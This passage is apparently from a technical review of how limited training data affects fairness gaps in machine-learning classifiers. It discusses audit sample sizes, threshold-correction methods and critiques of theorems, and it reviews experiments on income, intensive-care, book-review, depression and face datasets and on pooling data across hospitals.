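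The required sample size also depends on the kind of gap. Singh and colleagues trained an income model on American survey data and compared its results for white and Black people. They calculated that an auditor would need 855 people to detect the model's 9-point difference in selection rates, 1,379 to detect its 11-point difference in true positive rates, and 6,540 to detect its 3-point difference in true negative rates. An auditor can also measure selection rates without waiting to learn anyone's true outcome, which for a loan can take years.

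### Enforcing equality on a few examples

A lender could respond to a measured gap by setting a separate threshold for each group so that the measured true positive rates are equal. Suppose the two groups have identical distributions of scores, so that a single threshold would treat them equally. The lender takes 50 known repayers from each group and sets that group's threshold to approve 40 of them. The measured gap is now zero, but the share of *all* repayers above each threshold still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of almost 6 points. The correction therefore creates a real gap between the groups that averages about 6 points.

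The same procedure can help a lot when the real gap is large. In the original table, the lender had 120 repayers in A and 60 in B, and it equalized their false negative rates at 10%. Chance error would leave a real gap of about 4 points on average, which is not the equality the lender intended but is much better than a gap of 15 points.

*FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) presents a method that allows for this error. It starts with a finished model and considers many pairs of thresholds. For each pair, it computes an upper limit on the probability that the real gap exceeds a tolerance α, using only the ranking of the scores and no assumption about their distribution. It discards pairs whose limit exceeds δ and, from the rest, picks the pair with the lowest estimated error.

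Such a guarantee needs a minimum amount of data. For equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates, each group must have at least

log(δ/2)/log(1 − α)

true positives, rounded up. Demographic parity has the same minimum, but all members of the group count towards it. Equalized odds also restricts the false positive rate, so δ/4 replaces δ/2, and each group needs that many true positives and that many true negatives. With δ at 5%, the minimums are as follows.

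| Largest gap allowed | Demographic parity: people per group | Equal opportunity: true positives per group | Equalized odds: true positives, and as many true negatives, per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 | 36 | 42 |
| 5 points | 72 | 72 | 86 |
| 1 point | 368 | 368 | 437 |

The columns differ more than they appear to, because some count only repayers. In group B, where 30% of applicants would repay, the lender needs about 120 applicants to find 36 repayers and about 140 to find 42. For demographic parity it needs only 36 applicants. Demographic parity is therefore the easiest criterion to guarantee with few data, but it concerns selection rates, which the claim that error gaps shrink with data does not cover.

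These figures also ensure only that some acceptable pair of thresholds exists. At the minimum, a qualifying pair sets each threshold at the highest score among the group's known repayers, which refuses almost everyone and is an extreme form of levelling down. Because the method chooses the best of many pairs, a guarantee for the chosen pair requires dividing δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, the 36 in the table becomes 79.

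Li and colleagues compared their method, FaiREE, with FairBayes, an earlier method whose guarantee assumes unlimited data. On 1,000 simulated records with an allowed gap of 8 points, FairBayes left an average gap of 11.7 points, and the gap exceeded 26 points in 5% of trials. FaiREE's gap averaged 2.8 points and exceeded 7.3 points in 5% of trials, but it was less accurate than FairBayes (62.1% against 66.3%). When the allowed gap was 16 points, FaiREE was fairer and more accurate (66.9% against 64.6%).

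These accuracy figures are poor evidence about how much accuracy is lost by intervening early. In the simulation, 61% of people had the same outcome, so a rule that always predicted it would have been almost as accurate as either method. The comparison also left out an uncorrected classifier. The experiment does show that a method can far exceed its stated limit on the gap when it treats 1,000 records as if they were the whole population.

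### A second quantity to learn

An intervention can also need more data because it has more to estimate. Khurana, Ravichandran and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Guarantees for Fairness Aware Plug-In Algorithms*, studied a method that first estimates probabilities and then plugs them into the formula for the best classifier. An ordinary classifier of this kind needs only η(x), the probability of a good outcome for someone with features x. The version for equal opportunity also needs η̄(x), the probability that a person with those features *and* a good outcome belongs to a particular group. It predicts positive when

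[1 − (λ/π)(η̄(x) − c̄)] η(x) > c.

Here π is the overall share of good outcomes, c and c̄ set how heavily different errors count relative to each other, and λ sets the weight on fairness. If λ is zero, the rule is an ordinary threshold on η(x). If λ is positive, the rule lowers the scores of people whose features are typical of successful members of the chosen group and raises the scores of people whose features are typical of the other group. The rule can be applied without knowing anyone's group.

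Khurana and colleagues proved that with enough data this method comes as close as desired to the best achievable balance of accuracy and fairness. How much data is enough depends on the larger of the amounts needed to learn η and η̄ to a given precision, and on how many people are close to the decision boundary, where a small error in either estimate changes the prediction.

The lender can estimate η̄ only from people with good outcomes. If 1,000 records include 100 people from the minority and 30 of them repaid, the lender has just 30 minority examples to learn from, so η̄ may well be the harder function to estimate. But the theorem gives a sufficient amount of data, not a necessary one, so it doesn't prove that a fairness-aware classifier always needs more data than an ordinary one.

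### The population frontier and the estimated one

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025, revised October 2026) analyzes how limited data affect the whole range of compromises between two groups, red and blue. It covers linear models that predict a number, and it measures each group's error R as the average squared error. A single model has to serve both groups because American law on lending and hiring discourages separate ones.

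A model is on the population frontier if no other model does at least as well on red's error, blue's error and the gap between them, and better on at least one. When the groups have equal noise, and in some other cases, each model on the frontier minimises

λ R_red + (1 − λ) R_blue

for some weight λ between 0 and 1. Setting λ to red's share of the population gives the most accurate model overall. A higher weight on the smaller group shifts accuracy towards it, though beyond the point where the errors are equal this widens the gap again.

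Finding the population frontier would take unlimited data. With a finite sample, the lender can choose λ but can only estimate the model that goes with it. The estimated model always has at least a slightly higher weighted error, and it can divide the errors between the groups in a way the lender did not intend.

Sampling error can change the gap between groups much more than it changes the average error. Suppose a model has one feature, with a variance of 1 in both groups and equal noise. The best slope is 1 for red and 3 for blue, so a model with slope b adds (b − 1)² to red's error and (b − 3)² to blue's. If the groups are weighted equally, a slope of 2 minimizes the average error. It adds 1 to each group's error and leaves no gap. If a small sample gives a slope of 2.1 instead, red's added error rises to 1.21 and blue's falls to 0.81. The average rises by only 0.01, but the gap rises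 from zero to 0.40.

Fallah and colleagues proved the general version, in which the loss in the weighted objective is proportional to the square of the estimation error, while the shift between groups is generally proportional to the error itself. With a hundred times as much data, the typical estimation error falls to a tenth, so the overall loss falls to a hundredth but the shift only to a tenth. In large samples, under somewhat stricter assumptions, either group has an almost even chance of doing better than under the ideal model, though both can't do so at once because the weighted error never falls below the ideal model's.

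Chen and colleagues' measure, Γ, leaves out shifts of this kind because it averages each group's error over many possible training sets before taking the difference. If half of the training sets gave a slope of 1.9 and half gave 2.1, both groups would have the same average error and Γ would be zero, yet every model would have a gap of 0.40. A lender uses one model at a time, so its applicants would face that gap.

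### Who bears the estimation error

The lender can predict some of the extra error that scarce data causes in each group if it already knows how the features are distributed there, perhaps from a large file of applications, and lacks only data on repayment. The expected extra error then depends on how widely the group's features vary. The same mistake in a slope shifts predictions more for people far from zero on that feature, so a group whose feature has 2.5 times the spread has 2.5², or 6.25, times the extra error.

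Equal sample sizes don't solve this, because both groups share the model and its mistakes. In simulations with 30 examples from each group, the group with the wider spread lost more. When the groups had the same spread but one had 50 examples and the other 30, they lost about the same amount.

If the lender must also estimate how the features are distributed, the loss has two parts. The *variance term* comes from uncertainty about how the features predict the outcome in each group. The *bias term* comes from uncertainty about the distribution of the features, and it is distinct from the model bias described earlier. Even a lender that knew the slopes were 1 and 3 couldn't find the right compromise without knowing how widely the feature varied in each group. If a small sample made blue's variance look 20% too large, the estimated compromise would be 2.09 instead of 2. The bias term grows with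 the square of the distance between the groups' best coefficients, and it disappears if those coefficients are the same.

Fallah and colleagues also found a systematic distortion in their simulations. When a lender put most of the weight on one group, the model it got from the sample matched, on average, a more even weighting than the lender had chosen.

### How to divide a sampling budget

The two terms have different implications for data collection. If the lender knows the distribution of the features, and they vary equally in every direction, the best ratio of red to blue examples is approximately

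n_red/n_blue = λσ_redρ_red/[(1 − λ)σ_blueρ_blue],

where σ² is the noise in the outcome and ρ is the spread of the features. More of the budget goes to the group with the greater weight, the noisier outcomes or the more varied features. Minimising the bias term instead calls for equal numbers from both groups (if their features are about equally prone to extreme values), whatever the weights. In simulations without prior knowledge of the features, the best allocation moved from near λ towards an even split as the groups' coefficients grew further apart.

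This differs from Rolf and colleagues' formula, which gave a 10% minority about 19% of the training set in the earlier example. Under the linear model, a minority with a weight of 10% should make up 10% of the examples if the groups are alike and closer to half if they differ greatly. A lender that cannot tell which case applies has good reason to oversample the minority.

The theory also gives a rough estimate of how much giving a small group more weight early increases error. With 900 majority examples, 100 minority examples, and ten features that have the same known normal distribution in both groups, the expected loss from estimation is about 1.0% of the noise if the weights match the population. If the two groups get equal weight, it is 3.1%, because the model then relies heavily on the minority's 100 examples. Ten times as much data would reduce these losses to about 0.1% and 0.3%.

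So fairness reduces accuracy more when data are scarce, and the extra loss shrinks as data arrive, which supports the advice to wait. But in this example the extra loss is only 2% of the noise. The theory covers weighted averages, so it doesn't directly apply to hard constraints such as exactly equal error rates. The same mechanisms appear in an extension to logistic regression, the usual linear method for yes-or-no outcomes.

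### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, June 2026) makes a much stronger claim, which its theorems do not establish: that learning from finite data makes disparity unavoidable even when a perfectly fair and accurate solution exists, and that strict fairness may require exponentially many examples. If the claim were right, early intervention could be impractical.

All three theorems use a ratio of errors instead of a difference, partly because American employment regulators compare selection rates that way. The ratio ε is the error rate outside some group b divided by the error rate inside it, so parity means ε = 1. In the first theorem, even the best rule makes errors in group b at a rate of f, so at parity the error rate in the whole population must be at least f. Where noise differs between the groups, this is the levelling down that already followed from Chen and colleagues'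 proposition. The third theorem replaces f with the lowest error that the chosen type of model can reach.

Under the first theorem, accuracy and fairness conflict only if the lowest achievable error rate differs between groups. If noise is 10% in both groups, the best possible rule has equal error rates and an overall error of 10%, which satisfies the bound exactly. Than's reading of the theorem, that any decision rule is "either bad or unfair", is therefore too broad.

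The second theorem covers finite data. It assumes there is no noise, so a perfect classifier exists, and it replaces the denominator of the ratio with a small constant c whenever group b's error falls below c. Under these conditions, for every learning method there is some population in which the expected ratio is at least 1/4.

The theorem's lower bound of 1/4 allows a ratio of 1, which is perfect parity. For example, a method that ignores the data and tosses a coin for each prediction is wrong half the time in both groups, so its ratio is exactly 1 for any c up to one half. The bound excludes only an expected ratio below 1/4, which would mean that people outside group b had far *fewer* errors than people inside it.

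The theorem's proof sets a minimum for the error outside group b but does not compare it with the error inside. The proof divides everyone outside group b into at least twice as many cells as there are training examples and assigns each cell a random outcome. The training set leaves at least half of the cells unseen, and the learner can only guess their outcomes, so its expected error outside group b is at least 1/4. Because the error inside group b is at most 1, the ratio of the error outside to the error inside is also at least 1/4.

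A weaker conclusion still holds. In the population that the proof constructs, everyone in group b has the same outcome, and a model that learned this perfectly would have an expected error gap of at least 25 points. But this is a worst case with no pattern to learn outside group b, and the construction adds more cells whenever the training set grows. In any one such population, more data would reveal more cells and the gap would eventually close. The theorem is therefore compatible with the claim that gaps shrink with data.

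The exponential requirement comes from a corollary that the worst-case overall error is at least c(1 − p)/4, where p is group b's share of the population. Than lets c shrink very slowly as data grow, treats this as strict enforcement of fairness, and concludes that low error then takes exponentially many examples. But c is a constant in the definition of the ratio, not a requirement on the learner. The bound holds for every c at once, including c = 1, for learners that ignore fairness. It restates the familiar fact that no method can learn outcomes that follow no pattern, and it does not show that fairness makes low error harder to reach.

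### When a noisy correction still helps

The sounder reason for caution is that a lender with few data does not know how large a gap it should remove. This is an argument against forcing a measured gap to zero, and it leaves room for smaller corrections. Let g be the real gap and s the standard error of its estimate. Suppose the lender moves its thresholds to remove a fraction k of the measured gap. If the thresholds have the intended effect, the expected squared gap that remains is

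(1 − k)²g² + k²s².

Removing the whole measured gap (k = 1) leaves an expected squared gap of s², where s is the standard error of the measured gap. This is an improvement only if the real gap is larger than s. With 50 true positives per group, s is about 8 points. If the real gap is 5 points, removing the whole measured gap would raise the expected squared gap from 25 to 64, while removing 28% of the measured gap would lower the expected squared gap to 18.

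For the lender in the original table, s is about 6 points. If the real gap is 15 points, a full correction cuts the expected squared gap from 225 to about 39. The best partial correction, 85%, cuts it to 33, so the lender has little to gain from finding the ideal fraction.

Small corrections also reduce accuracy only slightly. Applicants who score just below 50% are almost as likely to repay as to default, so approving them adds few errors on balance. The best fraction, g²/(g² + s²), depends on the unknown real gap, but any fraction below twice the best one leaves a smaller expected squared gap than no correction. The exception is a real gap of zero, when every correction of this kind increases the expected squared gap.

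## Experiments that enlarge the training set from the same source

Theory leaves open how fast error gaps shrink on real data and where they level off. Researchers usually study this by subsampling a large dataset. They set part of it aside for testing, train models on random subsets of increasing size from the rest, and record each group's error. The small subsets represent a developer with little data, and the large ones represent the same developer after waiting for more. Every record comes from the same source, so only the amount of data changes.

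Chen and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on three datasets, and the 40% figure comes from the first.

### Predicting income

The first dataset was Adult, the 32,561 census records described earlier. The models used 105 features, excluding sex. At each training size, the researchers averaged the results of 50 random splits and kept at least 20% of the records for testing. With random forests, both error rates fell as the training set grew, and the gap between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40% between 1,000 and 10,000 records. The researchers then fitted power-law curves to project the gaps for unlimited data.

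The table compares those projections with the gaps in a model trained on about 26,000 records, or 80% of the total. The intervals for the gaps combine the separate 95% intervals that Chen and colleagues gave for men and women.

| | Men | Women | Gap, in points | Projected limiting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 38.8% | 44.8% | 6.0 ± 6.9 | about 4 |
| False positive rate | 11.1% | 3.3% | 7.8 ± 1.4 | about 8 |

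The 40% fall is in the false negative gap, which is the less certain of the two. Its interval runs from −0.9 to 12.9 points and so includes zero. The interval is wide because the test set contained only about 230 women who earned more than $50,000. Averaging over 50 splits gives a steadier estimate, but every split draws on the same people, and the whole dataset has fewer than 1,200 such women. Even testing on all of them would leave a margin of about 3 points either way. The downward trend is more certain than the size of the gap at any one training size, because the test cases always come from the same pool of people.

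The false positive gap is clearly real, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it: it was 7.8 points with 26,000 records, and the projection for unlimited data is 8. The false negative gap could still shrink by about 2 points, a third of its size. The experiment therefore supports waiting for more data when the sample is small and the concern is false negatives. A developer who already had 26,000 records, or who worried about wrongly placing people above the line, would have little reason to wait.

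Chen and colleagues also tried to estimate the noise directly. One method, which compares each person with the most similar others in the data, put it at 10 to 19% for men and 4 to 7% for women. If those figures are right, men will still have a higher overall error than women. But a second method put the noise at no more than 4% for men and 2.7% for women. The two sets of bounds do not overlap for either sex, so at least one is wrong. Both methods give higher figures for men, whose outcomes therefore look harder to predict.

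The gap was larger than average among executives and managers, who made up 12% of the sample. In this group, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of the high-earning women and 46% of the high-earning men. The researchers suggested dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, which means collecting more detail about each person instead of adding people to the sample.

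The 40% figure is harder to apply to a real developer because the researchers tuned the random forest only once, on the entire dataset, though they tuned the other models separately at each training size. A developer with 1,000 records could not tune a forest on 26,000. Settings that suit the larger number may also let the forest fit chance patterns in the smaller sample, which would make its errors there unnecessarily large. The effect on the gap is unclear.

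### Predicting death in intensive care

The second dataset held clinical notes on 25,879 adults at a Boston hospital. A logistic regression used the 10,000 most frequent words in notes from the first 48 hours to predict which patients would die in hospital. Chen and colleagues measured error as the average probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, and compared it across five self-reported ethnic groups. White patients were the largest group, at 71%.

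Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only about 3% of the sample, and patients in the "Other" category, at about 15%, had the highest. If the amount of data were the main cause of the gaps, white patients, the largest group, should have had the lowest error. Death rates do not explain the pattern either, since Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates (10.3% and 10.9%) but had quite different errors.

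As the training set grew, error fell in all five groups, but only some of the gaps between pairs of groups narrowed. These trends are hard to interpret because some groups are small. About 86 Hispanic and 83 Asian patients died, so a test set with a fifth of the records would contain about 17 deaths from each group.

Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those in the "Other" category, and extra training data did not reliably reduce it in every group. The researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories for these patients instead of simply collecting more records. A later intensive-care study, *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), also found that a larger training set did not reliably improve results for particular groups, even when the added records came from the same source.

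### Predicting book ratings

The third dataset had 13,244 Goodreads reviews, 82% for books by men and 18% for books by women. The models used the words of each review to predict the reviewer's rating, from one to five stars. A random forest had an average squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, which correspond to typical errors of about 0.47 and 0.60 stars. The gap was well outside the margin of error.

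Adding more reviews in the same proportions lowered the error for both groups, but a difference remained at every size tested. The evidence that the gap would eventually close is that the fitted curves level off at nearly equal errors, 0.0011 for men's books and 0.0013 for women's. Both values are too low to be credible. An average squared error of 0.0011 would mean predicting ratings to within about 0.03 of a star from word counts alone, although two people can write much the same review and give different ratings. The errors must level off at higher values, and the experiment does not show whether those values are equal.

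Chen and colleagues then tried targeted sampling. They kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error of a linear regression on women's books dropped far below its error on men's books. They concluded that targeted sampling might eliminate the gap.

The result shows that the mix of the training data can matter more than its size. It also shows that a developer can overcorrect, since training on equal numbers of reviews of men's and women's books produced a large gap in the other direction. But the experiment gave the model less than a quarter of the roughly 8,700 reviews of men's books available for training, so part of the change may have come from the model predicting ratings of men's books less accurately. A publisher that kept all its reviews and added more reviews of women's books might see a smaller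 change in the gap.

### A larger and newer census dataset

In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) reached a less hopeful conclusion. They traced the Adult records to a 1994 government survey, rebuilt a slightly larger version, and made a new income dataset from a 2018 survey. They trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it, on each dataset and compared the true positive rates for white and Black people.

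| | 1994 survey | 2018 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Overall accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The second dataset was 32 times as large, and the gap in true positive rates was 3.3 points wider. Both groups' rates rose, but white people's rose more.

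This comparison cannot isolate the effect of dataset size, because several other things changed. The newer records came from a different survey 24 years later, and the models used different features. The $50,000 threshold also sat lower in the income distribution. In 1994 it was the 76th percentile of individual income, and the 88th among Black people. By 2018 more than a third of the people in the dataset earned above it. When Ding and colleagues moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000 in the 1994 data, the gap changed substantially even though the number of records stayed the same. A controlled test would compare a model trained on about 50,000 random records from 2018 with one trained on all the 2018 records.

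The size of the 2018 gap is better evidence than the change since 1994. With 1.6 million records and ten features, variance should be very small, so nearly all of the 14.8-point gap must come from noise or model bias. Ding and colleagues believed that well-tuned tree models already predicted nearly as well as possible on such data. If so, another million records would leave the gap almost unchanged.

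They used this to distinguish between two kinds of task. In tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, a perfect answer usually exists, so enough data can reduce every group's error towards zero. In predicting income from survey answers about a person's job and education, some errors will always remain because those answers do not determine income, and developers have to decide who bears them.

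### Changing the mix at a fixed size

A developer who cannot get more data may still be able to choose how much of it comes from each group. Rolf and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, online course records and Adult. In each, they held the size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0 to 100 percent, with ten trials at each step.

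Overall error barely changed across the middle of the range, though each group's error could change considerably. It rose sharply only near the extremes, for example when animals made up less than 10% of the photographs or older patients less than 20% of the skin images. A developer can therefore often trade one group's accuracy for another's with little loss of overall accuracy, without waiting for a larger dataset.

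They also tested reweighting, which counts each record from a scarce group several times instead of collecting more of them. It helped most in the image tasks when one group was almost absent, and the benefit shrank as the mix of groups improved. It made little difference with random forests on Adult and the course records, and it increased error with logistic regression on the book reviews. On the images, a method that trains the model to reduce the error of whichever group currently has the highest error did better than reweighting, but it too helped less than having a good mix from the start.

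Giving a record more weight adds no information. Suppose the lender has 900 records from group A and 100 from group B and wants the groups to count equally. It can give each record from B nine times the weight, but half of its estimate of the total error then depends on 100 people. If individual errors vary equally in both groups, that estimate has 2.8 times the variance it would have with 500 records from each. Rolf and colleagues proved more generally that a sample of the same size, with a different mix of groups and different weights, gives the same expected estimate with less variance, unless the original weights already match how much errors vary within each group.

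A group's share of the training data matters much more in some tasks than in others. In the fitted curves for the animal and vehicle photographs, a group's error depended almost entirely on how many examples came from that group. For the book reviews, course records and Adult, the total number of records mattered more. In the skin images, younger patients benefited from older patients' data but not the other way round.

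Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict which groups would benefit. They took models already trained on part of a dataset and trained them further on a fixed number of new examples, varying one group's share of these from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps. For a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients did not depend on whether the new examples included any older patients. For a model that classifies skin lesions, leaving out images from one source lowered accuracy on that source by almost 10%.

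The distance between the model's internal representations of the two groups predicted the difference better than three common explanations did. Groups did not reliably benefit more if they were scarce in the original training data, if the original model performed poorly on them, or if positive and negative cases were very unequal in number. If a model represents older and younger patients in nearly the same way, training on examples of either can improve its predictions for both. Alloula and colleagues proved a limited version of this for models in which only the last layer is retrained. A developer could therefore check the representations before paying to collect data on one group. The results are less informative about a group that is missing altogether, since the original models had already trained on a random sample of the full dataset.

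Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deleted a growing share of the disadvantaged group, up to all of it, from the training data of five tabular and two medical image datasets, but kept the group in the test set. They concluded that researchers overemphasise scarcity as a cause of unfairness, and that biased labels are a more serious cause. This agrees with the finding on the Adult dataset that the total number of records mattered more than the number from a particular group. If a model learns little from women's records that it could not learn from men's, collecting more records from women will not close the gap.

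Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, simulated projects that recruit people from several sites. Training sets that better matched the population often produced less fair classifiers, and oversampling a scarce group sometimes increased the bias against it.

### Detecting depression from tweets

The scarcest data in these experiments came from mental health research. Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, trained classifiers to detect depression from people's tweets. One dataset, CLPsych, had 950 users, half of whom had publicly reported a diagnosis. A larger one, Multitask, had 2,800 users, including some of the same people. The researchers inferred each user's gender and race from the language of the tweets and kept only high-confidence guesses. They combined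 Black, Asian and Hispanic users into one group because there were few of them.

To separate the effect of scarcity from other causes, the researchers drew equal numbers of users from each demographic group and gradually enlarged the samples, training 25 models at each size. Performance improved for every group, and they took the curves as evidence that more data would help close the gap between groups. But even with equal numbers, the classifiers made more errors on people of colour than on white users, so scarcity was not the only cause. Once a scarce group had no more users to add, its results kept improving as the researchers added people from other groups, so some of what the model learned from those groups also applied to the scarce one.

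They also tried balancing the larger dataset by leaving people out. The table shows the results as F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of depressed users the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

| | All data | Matched to estimated population | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
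| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Average gap in equal opportunity | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The training set with equal numbers from each group produced the smallest equal opportunity gap, but mostly because the other groups' scores fell. It improved the score for men of colour by only 0.03, which is within the margin of error, and lowered every other group's score by between 0.09 and 0.15. The dataset matched to the population helped men of colour much more, but it also lowered every other group's score. Neither result shows what would have happened if the researchers had balanced the data by recruiting more men of colour.

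The lowest-scoring group also differed between the two datasets. In CLPsych, women of colour scored lowest, at 0.41, while men of colour scored 0.76. In Multitask, women of colour scored highest, at 0.91, and men of colour scored 0.45. A developer who favoured women of colour because of the CLPsych result would have helped the group that later did best. This instability is a good reason to be cautious with small samples, but it doesn't show that the model is fair while data are scarce.

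### Classifying faces

*A Self-Supervised Learning Pipeline for Demographically Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (Ramachandran and Rattani, 2024) covers a much larger range of training set sizes, from 10,000 to 200,000 images. Ramachandran and Rattani trained a network to classify people's gender from photographs and compared results across racial groups. Most of the training used labels that another model had generated. The equalized odds difference measures how much true and false positive rates differ between groups.

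| Training images | Average accuracy | Worst-served group | Best-served group | Difference, in points | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 85.1% | 75.1% | 88.1% | 13.0 | 9.12 |
| 50,000 | 89.8% | 78.0% | 95.0% | 17.0 | 7.91 |
| 100,000 | 90.3% | 80.1% | 96.1% | 16.0 | 7.82 |
| 200,000 | 91.4% | 82.7% | 95.7% | 13.0 | 7.05 |

The equalized odds difference fell with each increase in training data, by 23% in all. The accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups first widened from 13 points to 17, because the first 40,000 extra images raised accuracy by 7 points for the best-served group and 3 for the worst-served. The next 150,000 mainly helped the worst-served group, and the gap returned to 13 points. At 50,000 images, fairness had therefore improved by the first measure and worsened by the second.

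Even the favourable measure improved slowly. If the equalized odds difference kept falling at the same rate, halving it would take about 3,200 times as much data. At the rate of the income experiment, halving the false negative gap would take about 23 times as much. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that the gaps could keep shrinking towards zero.

The highest error rate of any group fell from about 25% with 10,000 images to 17% with 200,000. The gap between the highest and lowest group error rates was the same at both sizes, but someone who cares mainly about the worst-served group would still count the fall as a clear gain.

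### What subsampling can and cannot establish

Subsampling is a good way to test whether the amount of data caused a change in a gap, provided that nothing else changes with it. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) shows how easily something else can change. The study gave a model a few solved cases, called demonstrations, before each diagnosis. When the researchers drew demonstrations from 5,000 cases instead of 2,500, the racial gap fell by 11 to 15 points, depending on the selection method.

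However, the gap also fell by almost 12 points, from 34.9 to 23.3, when the model received no demonstrations, so a larger supply of examples could not have caused that drop. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore have had another cause, perhaps a change in the test cases, and the result is not strong support for collecting more data.

The disparity between groups in one trained model can be a poor estimate of the disparity in the population, even with a large, fixed test set. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) ran simulations that increased the training data while keeping the evaluation set the same size. More training data improved the estimates of the population disparity, but the difference between the model's own disparity and the population's did not disappear quickly.

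Subsampling also cannot show a developer whether new records will resemble the existing ones, or how long they will take to arrive. A random tenth of a finished dataset has the same mix of people, the same variables and the same label quality as the whole, so the experiment shows only what happens if the next 9,000 records resemble the first 1,000.

Extrapolating beyond the largest subset also assumes that the fitted curve keeps its shape. Rolf and colleagues tested this with book reviews by acting as if they had only a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres. They fitted curves to the pilot, used them to choose the mix of genres for a larger dataset, and drew that dataset from reviews they had held back. Averaged over ten trials, the chosen mix gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than either equal numbers or the population's proportions, and it did not increase overall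 error.

Individual pilots were much less reliable. For a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share for one of the genres ranged from 0.02% to 4%. For 40,000 reviews, eight times the size of the pilot, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%. A real developer has only one pilot and would not know where in these ranges its recommendation fell. Refitting the curves to random resamples of the pilot would at least show how widely the recommendations vary. If they vary this much, it is safer to collect data in stages and refit the curves after each stage.

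## Experiments that add data from other sources

Few developers can enlarge a training set tenfold from one source, because the source runs out. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) uses eICU, a database of American intensive-care records from 208 hospitals, only 12 of which have more than 2,000 patient stays. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* counts 4,320 stays at the largest. In the 2018 income experiment, the gap fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. No hospital in eICU could repeat that step without waiting for thousands of new patients, so a hospital that wants more data sooner has to use another hospital's.

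Borrowed records reduce variance, as any extra records do, but they also cause distribution shift by making the training data less like the population the model will serve. Shen and colleagues point out that the learning curves in the 2018 paper assume no such shift. Irene Chen, the lead author of the 2018 paper, is also an author of the 2024 paper.

### When borrowed records help

Suppose the lender wants to estimate what share of group B's applicants would repay. The true share is 30%, and the lender has 100 past cases, so its estimate is typically off by 4.6 percentage points. Another lender offers 900 records of its own applicants from group B. If 32% of them repaid, the pooled estimate is about 1.8 points too high on average, but it is typically off by only 2.3 points. If 40% of them repaid, the pooled estimate is about 9 points too high, and adding more of these records would increase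 the error.

In this example, pooling helps when the two repayment rates differ by less than about 5 percentage points. If the lender had 1,000 cases of its own and borrowed 9,000, the limit would be 1.5 points. Borrowing data is therefore most useful to a developer with very little data.

Two intensive care studies are consistent with this. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) compared a European university hospital with an American one and concluded that outside data or models are useful only when local data are scarce or unavailable. In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025), a model trained on data from two Dutch hospitals did no better at either one than that hospital's own model. At a third hospital, it did slightly better than either single-hospital model, but the difference was within the margin of error.

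Those results are averages over all patients, and the added records can make predictions more accurate for one group and less accurate for another. Suppose one lender adds a second lender's records to its training data. If the second lender's applicants in group A repay at the same rate as the first lender's, but its applicants in group B repay at a different rate, pooling improves the estimate for A and can worsen the one for B. The error gap between the groups can then widen as the training set grows.

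### Adding hospitals to hospitals

Shen and colleagues trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using 1,500 patients from each of the 12 hospitals for training and 400 for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

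Adding a second hospital's records helped only in some cases. With logistic regression, records from Hospital 443 raised the AUC at Hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at Hospital 420 by 0.01. The researchers then looked for a way to predict which hospitals' records would be useful. Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another, although the share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53% across hospitals. Differences in death rates did not predict it either.

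A score based on the full records did somewhat better. To compute it, the researchers trained a separate classifier to tell which of two hospitals a record came from. The more accurate the classifier, the more the hospitals' records differ. Models tended to transfer worse between hospitals with more different records, with a correlation of −0.30. That accounts for only about 9% of the variation, but the score is easy to compute. Scores from 50 records correlated at 0.96 with scores from 2,000, so a hospital could ask for a small sample before negotiating for the rest.

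At Hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. The table compares each hospital before and after adding data from the three most similar hospitals. It shows that additions that helped patients overall did not reliably help the worst-served racial group.

| | Hospital 443, before | Hospital 443, after | Hospital 199, before | Hospital 199, after |
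|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the worst-served group | 58.3% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Gap between best- and worst-served groups | 32.9 points | 5.0 points | 19.8 points | 44.8 points |

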